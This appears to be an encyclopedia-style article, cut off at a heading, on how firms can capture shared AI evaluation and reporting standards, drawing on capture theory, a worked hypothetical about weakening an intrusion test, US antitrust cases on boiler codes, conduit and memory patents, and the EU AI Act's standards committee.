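# Standards capture in shared AI safety evaluation and reporting standards

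## What shared safety standards are and what it means to capture one

Standards capture occurs when the firms that a shared standard is meant to constrain gain control of it and shift it towards their own interests and away from the public's. The idea extends regulatory capture, a term that economists and political scientists have long applied to government agencies, to the committees, companies and software projects that write common rules. In artificial intelligence (AI), those rules mostly cover how to test a model for dangerous behaviour and how to report incidents in which a model causes harm or nearly does. Developers, outside evaluators and governments are writing such rules now, often together. Developers have much of the knowledge this work requires, so they can't simply be excluded.

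### What a standard contains

A standard here means an agreed written rule or method that many parties use, whether it is voluntary or backed by law. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) adopts a narrower definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which a standard is an agreed way to carry out a technical process. Experts in the subject develop it, and a recognised professional organisation typically approves and publishes it.

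An evaluation standard must specify at least the version of the model under test, the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the contents of the report. It does not have to set a pass mark. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, explains in *Role of Standards* (2024) that requirements contain "shall" statements, while guidelines mostly contain "should" or "may". The NTIA also explains that a standard can give ways to measure a risk without setting a threshold at which the risk becomes unacceptable. A developer can fully comply with a standard that has no such threshold and still release a model most people would consider too dangerous.

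An incident-reporting standard defines which events count, who must report them and how soon. It requires the report to describe the system, the date, the harm and the response. It also sets the reporting channel, meaning who receives the report and who may read it. Evaluation standards and reporting standards both usually come with a common format for recording results or incidents, so that people can compare records from different sources. Records in the same format may still not be comparable, because two laboratories can fill in the same "score" box with numbers from quite different tests.

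Many AI evaluations are not yet standards. Abdu and Jacobs point out that in other technologies, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI the evaluations came first, new ones keep appearing, and there is little agreement on which of them suits which purpose. A firm can therefore pick the test that makes its model look best, and it has no reason to capture a test until everyone has settled on one.

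### Who writes standards, and how they come to bind

Formal standards bodies have traditionally written standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which bring together national bodies, have worked jointly on AI standards since 2017. ISO has strict voting procedures and balance rules that stop any one interest group from dominating a committee. Some bodies also require members to disclose their patents. The process is slow, taking roughly three years from proposal to publication, and outsiders find it hard to follow. NTIA found that the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards people had cited to it cost more than $1,700 in total. It also found a draft AI standard that was available only to members or through a national member.

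From about the 1980s, consortia of private firms offered a faster way to set standards. Abdu and Jacobs recount that these consortia were faster because they skipped deliberation among many kinds of stakeholder and served a narrower set of interests. A single firm can also publish its own method and wait for others to copy it. Governments write standards themselves too, sometimes in great detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of the US federal standard for children's car seats, which runs to over 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which to wash the test dummies' clothes.

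Most standards begin as voluntary documents, but many become mandatory in law or in practice. Laws may incorporate them by reference, as US workplace safety rules often do with the standards of the American National Standards Institute. A court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable conduct, government buyers may require it before they sign a contract, and insurers may make it a condition of cover. World Trade Organization rules also put pressure on countries to follow international standards by forbidding protectionist departures from them. Habit adds to the pressure, because once most customers and competitors use one method, a firm that uses another has to explain why.

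When a guideline hardens in this way, its text usually stays the same while its force changes. A committee of engineers may draft a guide for its own convenience, and years later a court may treat it as the measure of due care. NTIA proposes bringing in more outside experts and affected groups as a guideline becomes binding. This is sensible, but those people would join after the main choices have been written down.

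### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture starts with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In Stigler's model, established firms want regulation because requirements such as licences keep out new competitors. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which firms press for rules too weak to protect anyone.

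Definitions of capture have multiplied since, but most require that industry influence policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 literature review for this point. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in their 2013 collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require anyone alleging capture to show that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry's own action moved it. A rule that happens to suit an industry is therefore not enough. Wei and colleagues include both requirements, defining capture as an outcome against the public interest that industry brings about through some identifiable mechanism.

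Under this definition, a regulator that fails through its own incompetence has not been captured, and neither has one that adopts a good rule because a company lobbied for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues for private over central government oversight, notes that capture does not require corruption. Engineers who sincerely believe that their employer's way of testing is the best one can skew a standard as effectively as a bribe could.

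Wei and colleagues' list of 15 mechanisms includes "private regulator capture", in which firms influence auditors or standards bodies rather than the government itself. Standards capture is similar. The main difference is that a captured standard can do damage even if no government adopts it, because buyers and insurers may rely on it directly.

Companies can help write a standard without capturing it. Most people who know how to test frontier models work or have worked for the companies that build them, and a standard written without them would probably be bad. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable". A committee full of developers' employees is therefore only a reason to look closely. People also invoke capture to argue against regulation. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that do this to rules they dislike, and Dickinson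 gives the danger of capture as one reason to pass few technology-specific laws.

To apply the definition to a particular standard, one can ask who could change it, whether they did, and who gained. The first question identifies the votes, contracts and passwords that give someone the power to act. That power alone means only that the standard is exposed to capture. The second question requires a record of an actual change or a blocked update, because a test left unchanged can become too lenient as models improve. The third requires tracing the effects to see whether a firm gained at the public's expense. A revision that makes a test both cheaper for developers and more accurate does not meet this condition, because everyone gains.

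The last of these questions is the hardest to answer. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 distinct goals. A practical solution is to judge a standard by its own stated purpose. For example, a test meant to reveal dangerous behaviour has got worse if it reveals less of it.

### One record, six ways in

In a hypothetical case, twelve developers form a consortium and agree to record how often their models help a user break into a computer network. Each test produces a one-page record.

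| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 4 |
| Test version | Intrusion Test 2.1 |
| Score | 40 failures on 400 prompts (10%) |
| Grader | Arbiter, a model that Heron's developer owns |
| Recipient | The consortium's secretariat |

The most obvious way to capture a standard is to hold seats on the committee that sets it. Suppose Heron's developer and its allies have the votes to adopt version 2.2, which drops 60 prompts as unrealistic, and that 24 of Heron's 40 failures came from those prompts. Heron's failure rate falls from 10% to 4.7% (16 failures on 340 prompts), though the model is as dangerous as before. The dropped prompts may really have been unrealistic, but an outsider cannot tell without seeing them and the committee's reasons for dropping them.

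Funding is a less visible way to capture a standard. If Heron's developer pays two of the three engineers who maintain the test, work on harder prompts can be postponed year after year without anyone voting to delay it. Abdu and Jacobs mention funding and committee composition together as ways companies have sought to control the research behind standards.

The grader determines whether an answer counts as help. Here it is a proprietary component, which means that one party owns this part of the shared standard and the others can neither inspect nor replace it. Suppose 28 of the 40 failures were partial answers, useful to an intruder but incomplete. An update that makes Arbiter pass them cuts the failures to 12, or 3%. The record still reads "2.1" because the prompts have not changed, so a reader who compares it with last year's will conclude that Heron has become safer.

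The licence governs what others may do with the test. The test's owner could forbid users from publishing scores without consent, or from building a rival test with the same prompts. The second restriction matters most when people are unhappy, because it blocks a fork, a copy that others could develop without the owner's permission.

Another part of a standard is the reference implementation, the software that most users run to apply it. Suppose the written rule requires ten attempts at each prompt and counts a prompt as a failure if at least one answer is harmful, but the software makes only one attempt unless the user changes a setting. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in a hundred on any prompt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. On 400 prompts, the written rule would produce around 38 failures, while the software's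 default setting would produce around four. Few users will read the rule closely enough to notice the difference, so in practice the software determines what the standard means.

Finally, the reporting channel can prevent a score from having consequences without changing the score itself. If the secretariat shows individual records only to members and publishes just a yearly average, Heron's competitors learn about the 10% but its customers do not. The stakes are higher for incident reports, because an authority cannot investigate a report it never receives.

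The other eleven developers and their customers would put up with this mostly because switching to another standard is hard. After three years, there may be several hundred records in the common format, contracts that name the test, and staff who know the software. A developer that moves to a better test can no longer compare its new results with its own past results or with everyone else's current ones. These obstacles are called switching costs. A user stays as long as the harm from a worsening standard, *d*, is smaller than the cost of leaving, *c*, so whoever controls the standard can let it worsen until *d* reaches *c* before users start to leave.

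What each loses by leaving also depends on what the others do. All eleven might be better off if they moved to a new test together, yet each would lose by going first. Common formats in general have this problem, because the comparability that makes them useful also makes them hard to leave.

### What the evidence on AI firms shows so far

The invented case shows what is possible, but the most direct evidence of what AI companies actually do is still Wei and colleagues' interview study. They held 17 semi-structured interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke with two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and ten people from civil society, four of whom worked in Europe. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models.

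Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms, including by supplying the default standards and metrics. One interviewee complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the ultimate goal of AI ethics. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, academic capture (influence through the funding and promotion of researchers) in ten, and information management (the selective release or withholding of facts) in nine. The social or technical status of industry figures and the capture of the media each came up in seven.

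There is less material on standards bodies. Interviewees worried that industry could be over-represented on committees because it has more resources for the work, and that auditors move in the same circles as the firms they audit. Only one suggested that companies might be deliberately stalling a standards body. Another thought that large companies may want to write their existing practices into regulation, which would spare them new spending while forcing competitors to match them. This would be easy to miss in a standard, because the standard would appear to raise the general level of safety and might partly do so.

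Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying so. Their counts of how often interviewees mentioned each mechanism also have limits. The sample was not random, and the study focused on US policy and left out ways in which industry influence might benefit the public. The interviewer also showed people a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the counts partly reflect what people recognized from the table. The fifteen mentions of agenda-setting suggest that experts consider it widespread, but they are little evidence of how much it has changed policy.

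Later work has used documents instead of interviews. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for known patterns of corporate capture in news articles around large global AI events. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which likens the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is a good source for studying public campaigns, but it probably wouldn't include a change to a grader.

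A study of public comments, however, suggests that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least through that channel. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. This fits the earlier interviews, where only one expert brought up information overload.

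Tran and colleagues did find that citations to a commenter's own work were concentrated among a few commenters. Of the 779 they examined, 38 (5%) made 54.8% of these citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses. The risk that regulators repeatedly hear one party's evidence seems to lie more with particular organisations than with industry as a whole.

Citations are an odd proxy for influence, though, because a company with good access to officials may not need to cite sources. Many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed anything. For federal rules in general, they cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies cited public comments, they left the binding text unchanged roughly two-thirds of the time.

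## Boiler codes, electrical conduit and memory chips: three earlier standards disputes

Interviews and comment letters show how much influence people think AI companies have, but they seldom show one firm changing one rule. Court cases from older industries do, because litigation forces companies to hand over letters and testify under oath. Three US antitrust disputes, over boiler parts, electrical tubing and computer memory, left unusually full records. In the boiler and tubing cases, firms used a standards body against a competitor. In the memory case, regulators accused a firm of hiding patents from a standards body whose members later had to pay to use them.

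### A letter about a boiler part

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit association that publishes a safety code for boilers. By 1982, 46 US states had adopted the code. One section covers low-water fuel cutoffs. These devices stop the fuel when the water in a boiler falls too low, because a boiler that burns without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for cutoffs for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, entered it in the mid-1960s. Hydrolevel's cutoff had a short time delay because water surges and bubbles in a working boiler. Without the delay, the cutoff's probe would have shut off the fuel while the overall water level was still safe.

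In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer, switched to Hydrolevel. Justice Harry Blackmun (1982) described M&M's response in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp*. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this section of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, worded to get a "no".

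The letter went out under the name of a different M&M vice president. As was routine, ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, the subcommittee's chairman, so he answered a question he had helped to write. The rules let him reply without consulting the subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as "unofficial". The secretary of the main boiler committee, a full-time ASME employee, signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

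Hardin replied that a time delay would leave no assurance that the water stayed above the danger point. The appeals court later noticed that this doesn't follow. If the water can fall two centimetres during the delay, an installer can mount the probe two centimetres higher. M&M nevertheless instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code.

Hydrolevel heard about the reply months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. In June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of its earlier reply and closed with a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, an ASME committee investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter, and concluded that everyone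 had acted properly. His role came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

James and Hardin changed what buyers believed the code meant, which was as bad for Hydrolevel as a change to the code itself would have been. There is direct evidence that M&M gained. In 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James on because he was good at getting code-writing committees to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and credited this strategy for a market share above 70%. Boiler users got no extra safety, since the code already required every cutoff to act before the water fell below the visible part of the gauge.

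M&M and Hardin's employer settled, so the courts had to decide whether ASME should pay too. Blackmun and four colleagues held that it should, under a doctrine called apparent authority. An organisation is liable for an agent's wrongdoing if outsiders reasonably believe he is speaking for it, even when he is acting only for his own employer. ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the conduct or if its agents had meant to benefit it. Blackmun objected that an approval test would reward ASME for knowing as little as possible about what its volunteers did. He also thought that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent a repeat. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the result but not this reasoning, because the jury had already found ASME liable on the narrower grounds ASME proposed.

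In the ruling, Blackmun declined to say how far standards bodies' liability extends, and he noted that nobody in the case was challenging a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety. A committee that honestly interprets its standard and finds that a firm's product falls short is in a much stronger position than ASME was.

Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting with two others, worried that the ruling would harm volunteer bodies and predicted that ASME might stop answering questions altogether. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had led to a judgment of more than $7 million against it. M&M had settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. Powell was right that the party that gained least faced the largest bill, though the appeals court had already found the award excessive and sent it back.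 His argument that associations have no adequate way to protect themselves was less convincing, because ASME had by then begun to publish all its written answers and had found some that needed correcting while reviewing them for publication.

### Recruits for a vote on plastic tubing

Hydrolevel's opponents needed two well-placed men, while the steel industry in the electrical conduit case needed, and recruited, a few hundred people to attend a meeting.

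The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private membership body, revises the National Electrical Code every three years. State and local governments routinely write the code into law, and private laboratories use it to certify products. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, asked the NFPA to approve flexible plastic tubing for carrying electrical wires through walls and floors. The tubing competed with steel conduit, which Allied Tube & Conduit made. The responsible NFPA panel first rejected the proposal and then, in December 1979, approved it. The next step was a vote at the annual meeting in May 1980.

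Allied agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members who would vote the proposal down. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* records that Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people. They included employees and sales agents. Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, said in the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) that one was the wife of a sales director. The NFPA had 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote. The steel companies together brought 230 votes, and the proposal lost by 394 to 390.

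If all 230 voted against the tubing, the other voters favoured it by 390 to 164, or about 70%. The 784 people who voted made up only 2.5% of the membership. Packing a meeting takes fewer people when turnout is this low, because a group needs to outnumber only those who would have come anyway.

Frankel defended all this as ordinary democracy. The NFPA openly treated its members as representatives of interest groups, and companies could tell their representatives how to vote. He also stressed that Carlon had further chances. The company appealed to the NFPA's Standards Council and board, then asked for an interim amendment, and lost each time. According to Frankel, the directors' unresolved doubts about safety contributed to the last refusal. In 1984 the NFPA allowed the tubing, but only in buildings of up to three storeys.

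The jury accepted that Carlon had had a full appeal and that the vote had not by itself decided the outcome. But it found that packing the meeting had been a substantial factor in the exclusion, had "subverted" the NFPA's consensus process, and had unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law would triple.

The trial judge threw out the verdict under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. The doctrine allows companies to lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law, even if they campaign dishonestly for a law that would hurt their competitors. The judge reasoned that the NFPA was "akin to a legislature" because so many governments adopted its code. Frankel told the Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted the code verbatim and another 19 with amendments.

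Judge Lumbard, writing for a unanimous appeals court, restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court affirmed his decision by seven votes to two on 13 June 1988, as Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* records. The Department of Justice and the FTC had argued that the right to petition the government protects access to government, not to a private association with commercial members. Justice William Brennan, writing more narrowly for the majority, held that a firm with an economic stake and a vote in a private body of market participants has no immunity for harm that the resulting standard causes by its own effect in the market. Carlon had sought damages only for this kind of harm, from the stigma of lacking the code's approval, and not for sales it lost because a city had banned the tubing.

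This distinction still limits the ruling. A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington to Private Standard-Setting Organization* describes a later case in which competitors had influenced a private body, and state agencies then decided whether to approve its standards. The court applied the immunity because it distinguished harm caused directly by government action from harm the standard causes in the market. So the more completely governments adopt a standard, the harder it may be to sue over how a company influenced it. Soon after the earlier ruling, Stephen Calkins (1988) wrote in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment* that it had created new uncertainties about the doctrine, although he saw some hope of resolving old ones.

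The ruling also left firms free to argue against a competitor's product. The two agencies wrote in their brief that presenting accurate technical information about its dangers would generally not break antitrust law. Frankel pointed out that both lower courts had accepted there was scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire. This makes Allied Tube an awkward example of standards capture, because although nobody disputes what the steel companies did and they clearly gained from it, the public may have lost less than Carlon did. The 1984 decision suggests that a complete ban was too broad but some restriction was reasonable, and people whom a steel company had paid to vote "no" were not going to work out how much.

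### Patents beneath a memory standard

Rambus invents memory technology and licenses it to manufacturers. In April 1990 its founders filed a patent application for a faster kind of computer memory, with a 62-page description and 150 claims. They then split it into several applications, which they could keep amending. In US patent law, a claim added later keeps the original date if the original description supports it. Rambus therefore didn't need to win a vote, because it could watch the industry settle on a design and then write claims that covered it and kept the 1990 date.

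In the early 1990s, memory makers were agreeing on common designs at the Joint Electron Device Engineering Council (JEDEC), which any company in the solid-state industry could join for a fee. Rambus attended its first meeting as a guest in December 1991 and joined in February 1992. JEDEC approved its first standard for synchronous memory in 1993. Rambus later claimed patent rights over two of the standard's features, a programmable delay before data arrives and a programmable number of data items per request. In 1995, members answered a survey about features for the next generation, including transferring data on both the rise and the fall of the clock signal. Rambus left in June 1996 and wrote that its licensing terms "may not be consistent with the terms set by standards bodies". JEDEC adopted the next standard in 1999, with four features that Rambus said it owned.

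That year Rambus began telling manufacturers that they were infringing its patents. Manufacturers could hardly avoid the patents, because about 90% of production followed JEDEC's standards. Some paid for licences, and others went to court.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Rambus in 2002 with deceiving JEDEC to gain a monopoly. An administrative judge dismissed the case, but the commissioners overruled him in 2006. They acknowledged that JEDEC's disclosure policy was "not a model of clarity", but found that members expected one another to reveal relevant patents and applications. They capped Rambus's royalties at 0.25% on the older standard and 0.5% on the newer one for three years, then at zero.

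In April 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington set this decision aside, in an opinion republished by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). The FTC had concluded that if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would either have left Rambus's technologies out or made the company promise reasonable royalties. The deception broke antitrust law only if JEDEC would have left them out, because it would then have driven competing technologies from the market. Otherwise it only let Rambus charge more, and a company that already has a lawful monopoly does not break the law on monopolisation just by using deceit to raise its prices. The FTC had not shown which would have happened. When it considered making Rambus license its patents for free, it had found too little evidence that JEDEC would have picked other technologies.

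Suppose Rambus would have had to promise a 0.5% royalty before the vote but could charge 2% after it. On $10 billion of annual sales, manufacturers would pay an extra $150 million a year. Their customers would probably bear some of that cost, but if JEDEC would have chosen Rambus's technology either way, no competing technology would have lost its place. People understandably found this result unsatisfying, because buyers would still pay more and JEDEC would have lost the chance to bargain for a lower price.

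The judges also had serious concerns about the evidence of deception. The FTC read JEDEC's policy as requiring members to disclose even planned amendments to pending patent applications, which companies normally guard as trade secrets. No one had clearly written down such a duty, so it was hard to say that a member had broken it.

Hiding patents was still risky after the ruling, because the FTC's case would have survived this objection if the agency had proved that Rambus would have lost the vote by disclosing its patents. *The D.C. Circuit's Rambus Decision* (2008), a law firm's note from the following month, asked in its title whether the clarification would be short-lived. Mondaq's *Antitrust Advisory* reported that the judges had also questioned whether the FTC could try again under its broader power over unfair competition. The full court refused the FTC's request to rehear the case,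 and the Supreme Court declined to take it in 2009. European regulators got further with a separate case, which Rambus settled in December 2009 by promising to charge no royalties on the two older standards and at most 1.5% on later ones for five years.

### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards, including ASME and the NFPA, but writes none itself. It approves their standards if the procedures used to develop them meet its Essential Requirements. Participation must be open to everyone whom a standard directly and materially affects, without undue financial barriers. The organisation must also balance the interests of participants, seek consensus, respond to objections and allow appeals.

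Openness would have done little to help Hydrolevel, which didn't know that anyone had asked about its product. In the other two cases, openness contributed to the problem. Allied's recruits got their votes by paying a fee and waiting 30 days, and Rambus got its seat at JEDEC in much the same way. A longer waiting period would have forced the steel companies to plan further ahead, but it would also have kept out people with legitimate reasons for joining late. Openness also takes time, because a standards body must announce its work, wait for comments and answer them.

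Under ANSI's usual test of balance, no single interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee voting on a safety standard, so manufacturers could have at most five seats on a committee of 15. For other standards, no category may hold a majority.

A balance rule would have changed nothing in Hydrolevel, because one man wrote the answer. Its categories also miss ownership ties between companies. James worked for the manufacturer M&M and Hardin for an insurer, so the rule would count them as representing different interests. But the conglomerate ITT owned a controlling stake in Hardin's company and acquired M&M within the year.

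The steel group packed a meeting of the NFPA's whole membership after the panel had approved the tubing. A one-third limit at that meeting would not have stopped the group, whose 230 votes were only 29% of the total. A limit on manufacturers as a class could also have hurt Carlon, since plastic and steel makers would have had to share the same seats. A balance rule would not have helped at JEDEC, because Rambus's advantage lay in what it knew. The main drawback of a balance rule is that competent people, usually unpaid, must be found for the remaining seats. This would be a serious difficulty in AI, where so much of the relevant experience is inside the developers.

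ANSI defines consensus as more than a simple majority but less than unanimity, and a typical rule requires two-thirds of the votes cast. This makes it harder to force a bad rule through, but also much easier to block a good one. The plastic tubing had 390 supporters and 164 opponents besides the steel companies' recruits. The steel companies needed 226 recruits to tie the vote and stop the tubing under a simple-majority rule, but would have needed only 32 under a two-thirds rule. A standard that needs frequent updates is especially vulnerable, because the side that prefers the old version only has to block changes.

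Appeals help when the people hearing them know the facts and have the power to act on them. Hydrolevel's complaint led to a partial correction more than a year after the original letter, and James took part in the process that produced it. Carlon lost its appeal to the NFPA's board because, as Brennan recounted, the board thought the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them. Appeals limited to procedure would often fail for the same reason. The manufacturers in the Rambus case had nothing to appeal until the standards were in use.

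*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2011) treats conflicts of interest on committees as acceptable if the parties are in balance, fully disclose their personal interests and act in good faith. In Hydrolevel, disclosure would have mattered most, together with a rule against members answering their own letters. Having the full subcommittee approve every answer would also have worked, but with 25,000 inquiries a year, it would have had to approve about 100 every working day. Publishing the answers, as ASME later did, takes much less work and lets the people with the most to lose check them. Disclosure would not have helped Carlon, because nobody at the meeting could have been in much doubt about what the steel companies wanted.

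Standards bodies usually rely on disclosure and licensing promises to deal with patents. ANSI encourages early disclosure but does not make companies search all their patents. The owner of a patent essential to a standard must be willing to license it either for free or on reasonable terms without unfair discrimination. If JEDEC had clearly required members to disclose patent applications as well as patents, other members would have had a chance to design around Rambus's claims or bargain with it, and the FTC would have had a better case. But to cover claims that Rambus had only planned, the rule would have had to make companies disclose unfinished legal work. Firms with valuable research might well have stayed away, and JEDEC would have lost their expertise.

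A licensing promise avoids some of this, since it protects users even from patents that nobody has mentioned. It would have worked on Rambus only if it had bound every member from the day it joined and continued to apply after it left. The word "reasonable" is also vague enough to be litigated for years, and some bodies have tried to fix this by asking patent holders to state a maximum price before the vote. The World Wide Web Consortium generally requires royalty-free licences, which are the clearest for users but unattractive to a company that depends on royalties, as Rambus did. Such a company can refuse to join and later sue companies that use the standard. Any pooling of patents in AI, such as the pool called SAIL, has the same gap, because an agreement among members can't bind an outsider.

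Antitrust law is the last resort, and it is slow. Eleven years passed between Hardin's letter and the Supreme Court's decision, and eight between the NFPA's meeting and Brennan's opinion. Congress also limited the liability of standards bodies in a 2004 law. A body that uses open, balanced, consensus-based procedures and notifies the government of its activities is liable for actual rather than triple damages. The law addresses much of Powell's worry about volunteers and gives bodies a financial reason to adopt these procedures. It does not cover the companies that take part, so a firm that packs a meeting today still risks triple damages unless it has an antitrust exemption of the kind under discussion for AI laboratories.

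## The European Union's harmonised standards for the AI Act

In the American disputes, private bodies wrote codes and governments adopted them afterwards. European Union legislators instead pass a law in general terms first, then ask private standards bodies to write the technical detail, as they have done for product safety since 1985. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The Act relies on a separate Code of Practice for the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

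### How a committee's text becomes a legal duty

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by issuing a standardisation request. It sent the first one for AI in May 2023 and an amended one in 2025, both to the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. These are private bodies whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the AI standards in five working groups of experts, while national delegations make the strategic decisions and vote. Once a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through the national bodies, and the members of CEN and CENELEC then hold a final vote. If the Commission is satisfied with the final text, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

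A standard that CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request is a harmonised standard, and citation gives it legal force. A company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the company meets the parts of the law the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but it must then prove that its method satisfies the law. However, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance.

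This gives the people who choose the wording a lot of power, because the Act itself is vague. For example, it requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't define how much risk that is. Suppose a standard required the maker of a hiring tool to test it on 500 men and 500 women and fix any statistically significant difference. If the tool rejects 50% of men and 60% of women, this test will detect the difference about nine times in ten. With 50 men and 50 women, it will detect it about one time in six. A committee that changed 500 to 50 would have made the legal duty much weaker without any legislator voting on the change. Most makers of high-risk systems also assess their own conformity, so they would run the test themselves.

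The Commission can block a bad standard but says it may not rewrite one. Seven of its officials are registered observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they cannot vote and do not draft. After the Commission cites a standard, member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. No public authority had this kind of control over the ASME subcommittee in the Hydrolevel case.

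### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so in January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one in *Bias baked in*. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles or whom others described as taking part, added a few names from conference biographies and similar pages, and interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. It found 143 apparent members.

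| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, and Amazon had two.

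These figures are rough. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions JTC 21 online, but consultants and company staff have a professional reason to advertise such work that civil servants may lack. The list was also incomplete, as the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200 and all 143 names were correct, the share of companies and consultancies could have been from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were.

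In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority, but in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched the previous March. People may have joined or left in between, but the difference could also depend on how consultants are classified. If they count as independent, the industry share reported by Corporate Europe Observatory falls from 55% to 38%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so outsiders cannot reliably classify them.

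A headcount also can't show who does the work or who decides. An officer of one national AI committee told the researchers that about twenty people there followed the subject and at most five wrote standards. National delegations hold the votes on JTC 21, so the membership of national committees probably matters more than the 143 names. The evidence on national committees is also better, because some national bodies publish their member lists. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee and more than half the members of the French and British committees. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

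A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries support the same point, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". A balance rule applied to each national committee separately would not detect this. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. However, a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

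The Commission defends industry's role with the usual argument about expertise and says that private companies are the main users of the standards. It also says that far more experts in law and fundamental rights are involved than in work on other product-safety standards. These points are reasonable, but they don't explain why the public can't know whom the experts work for.

### Did industry change the text?

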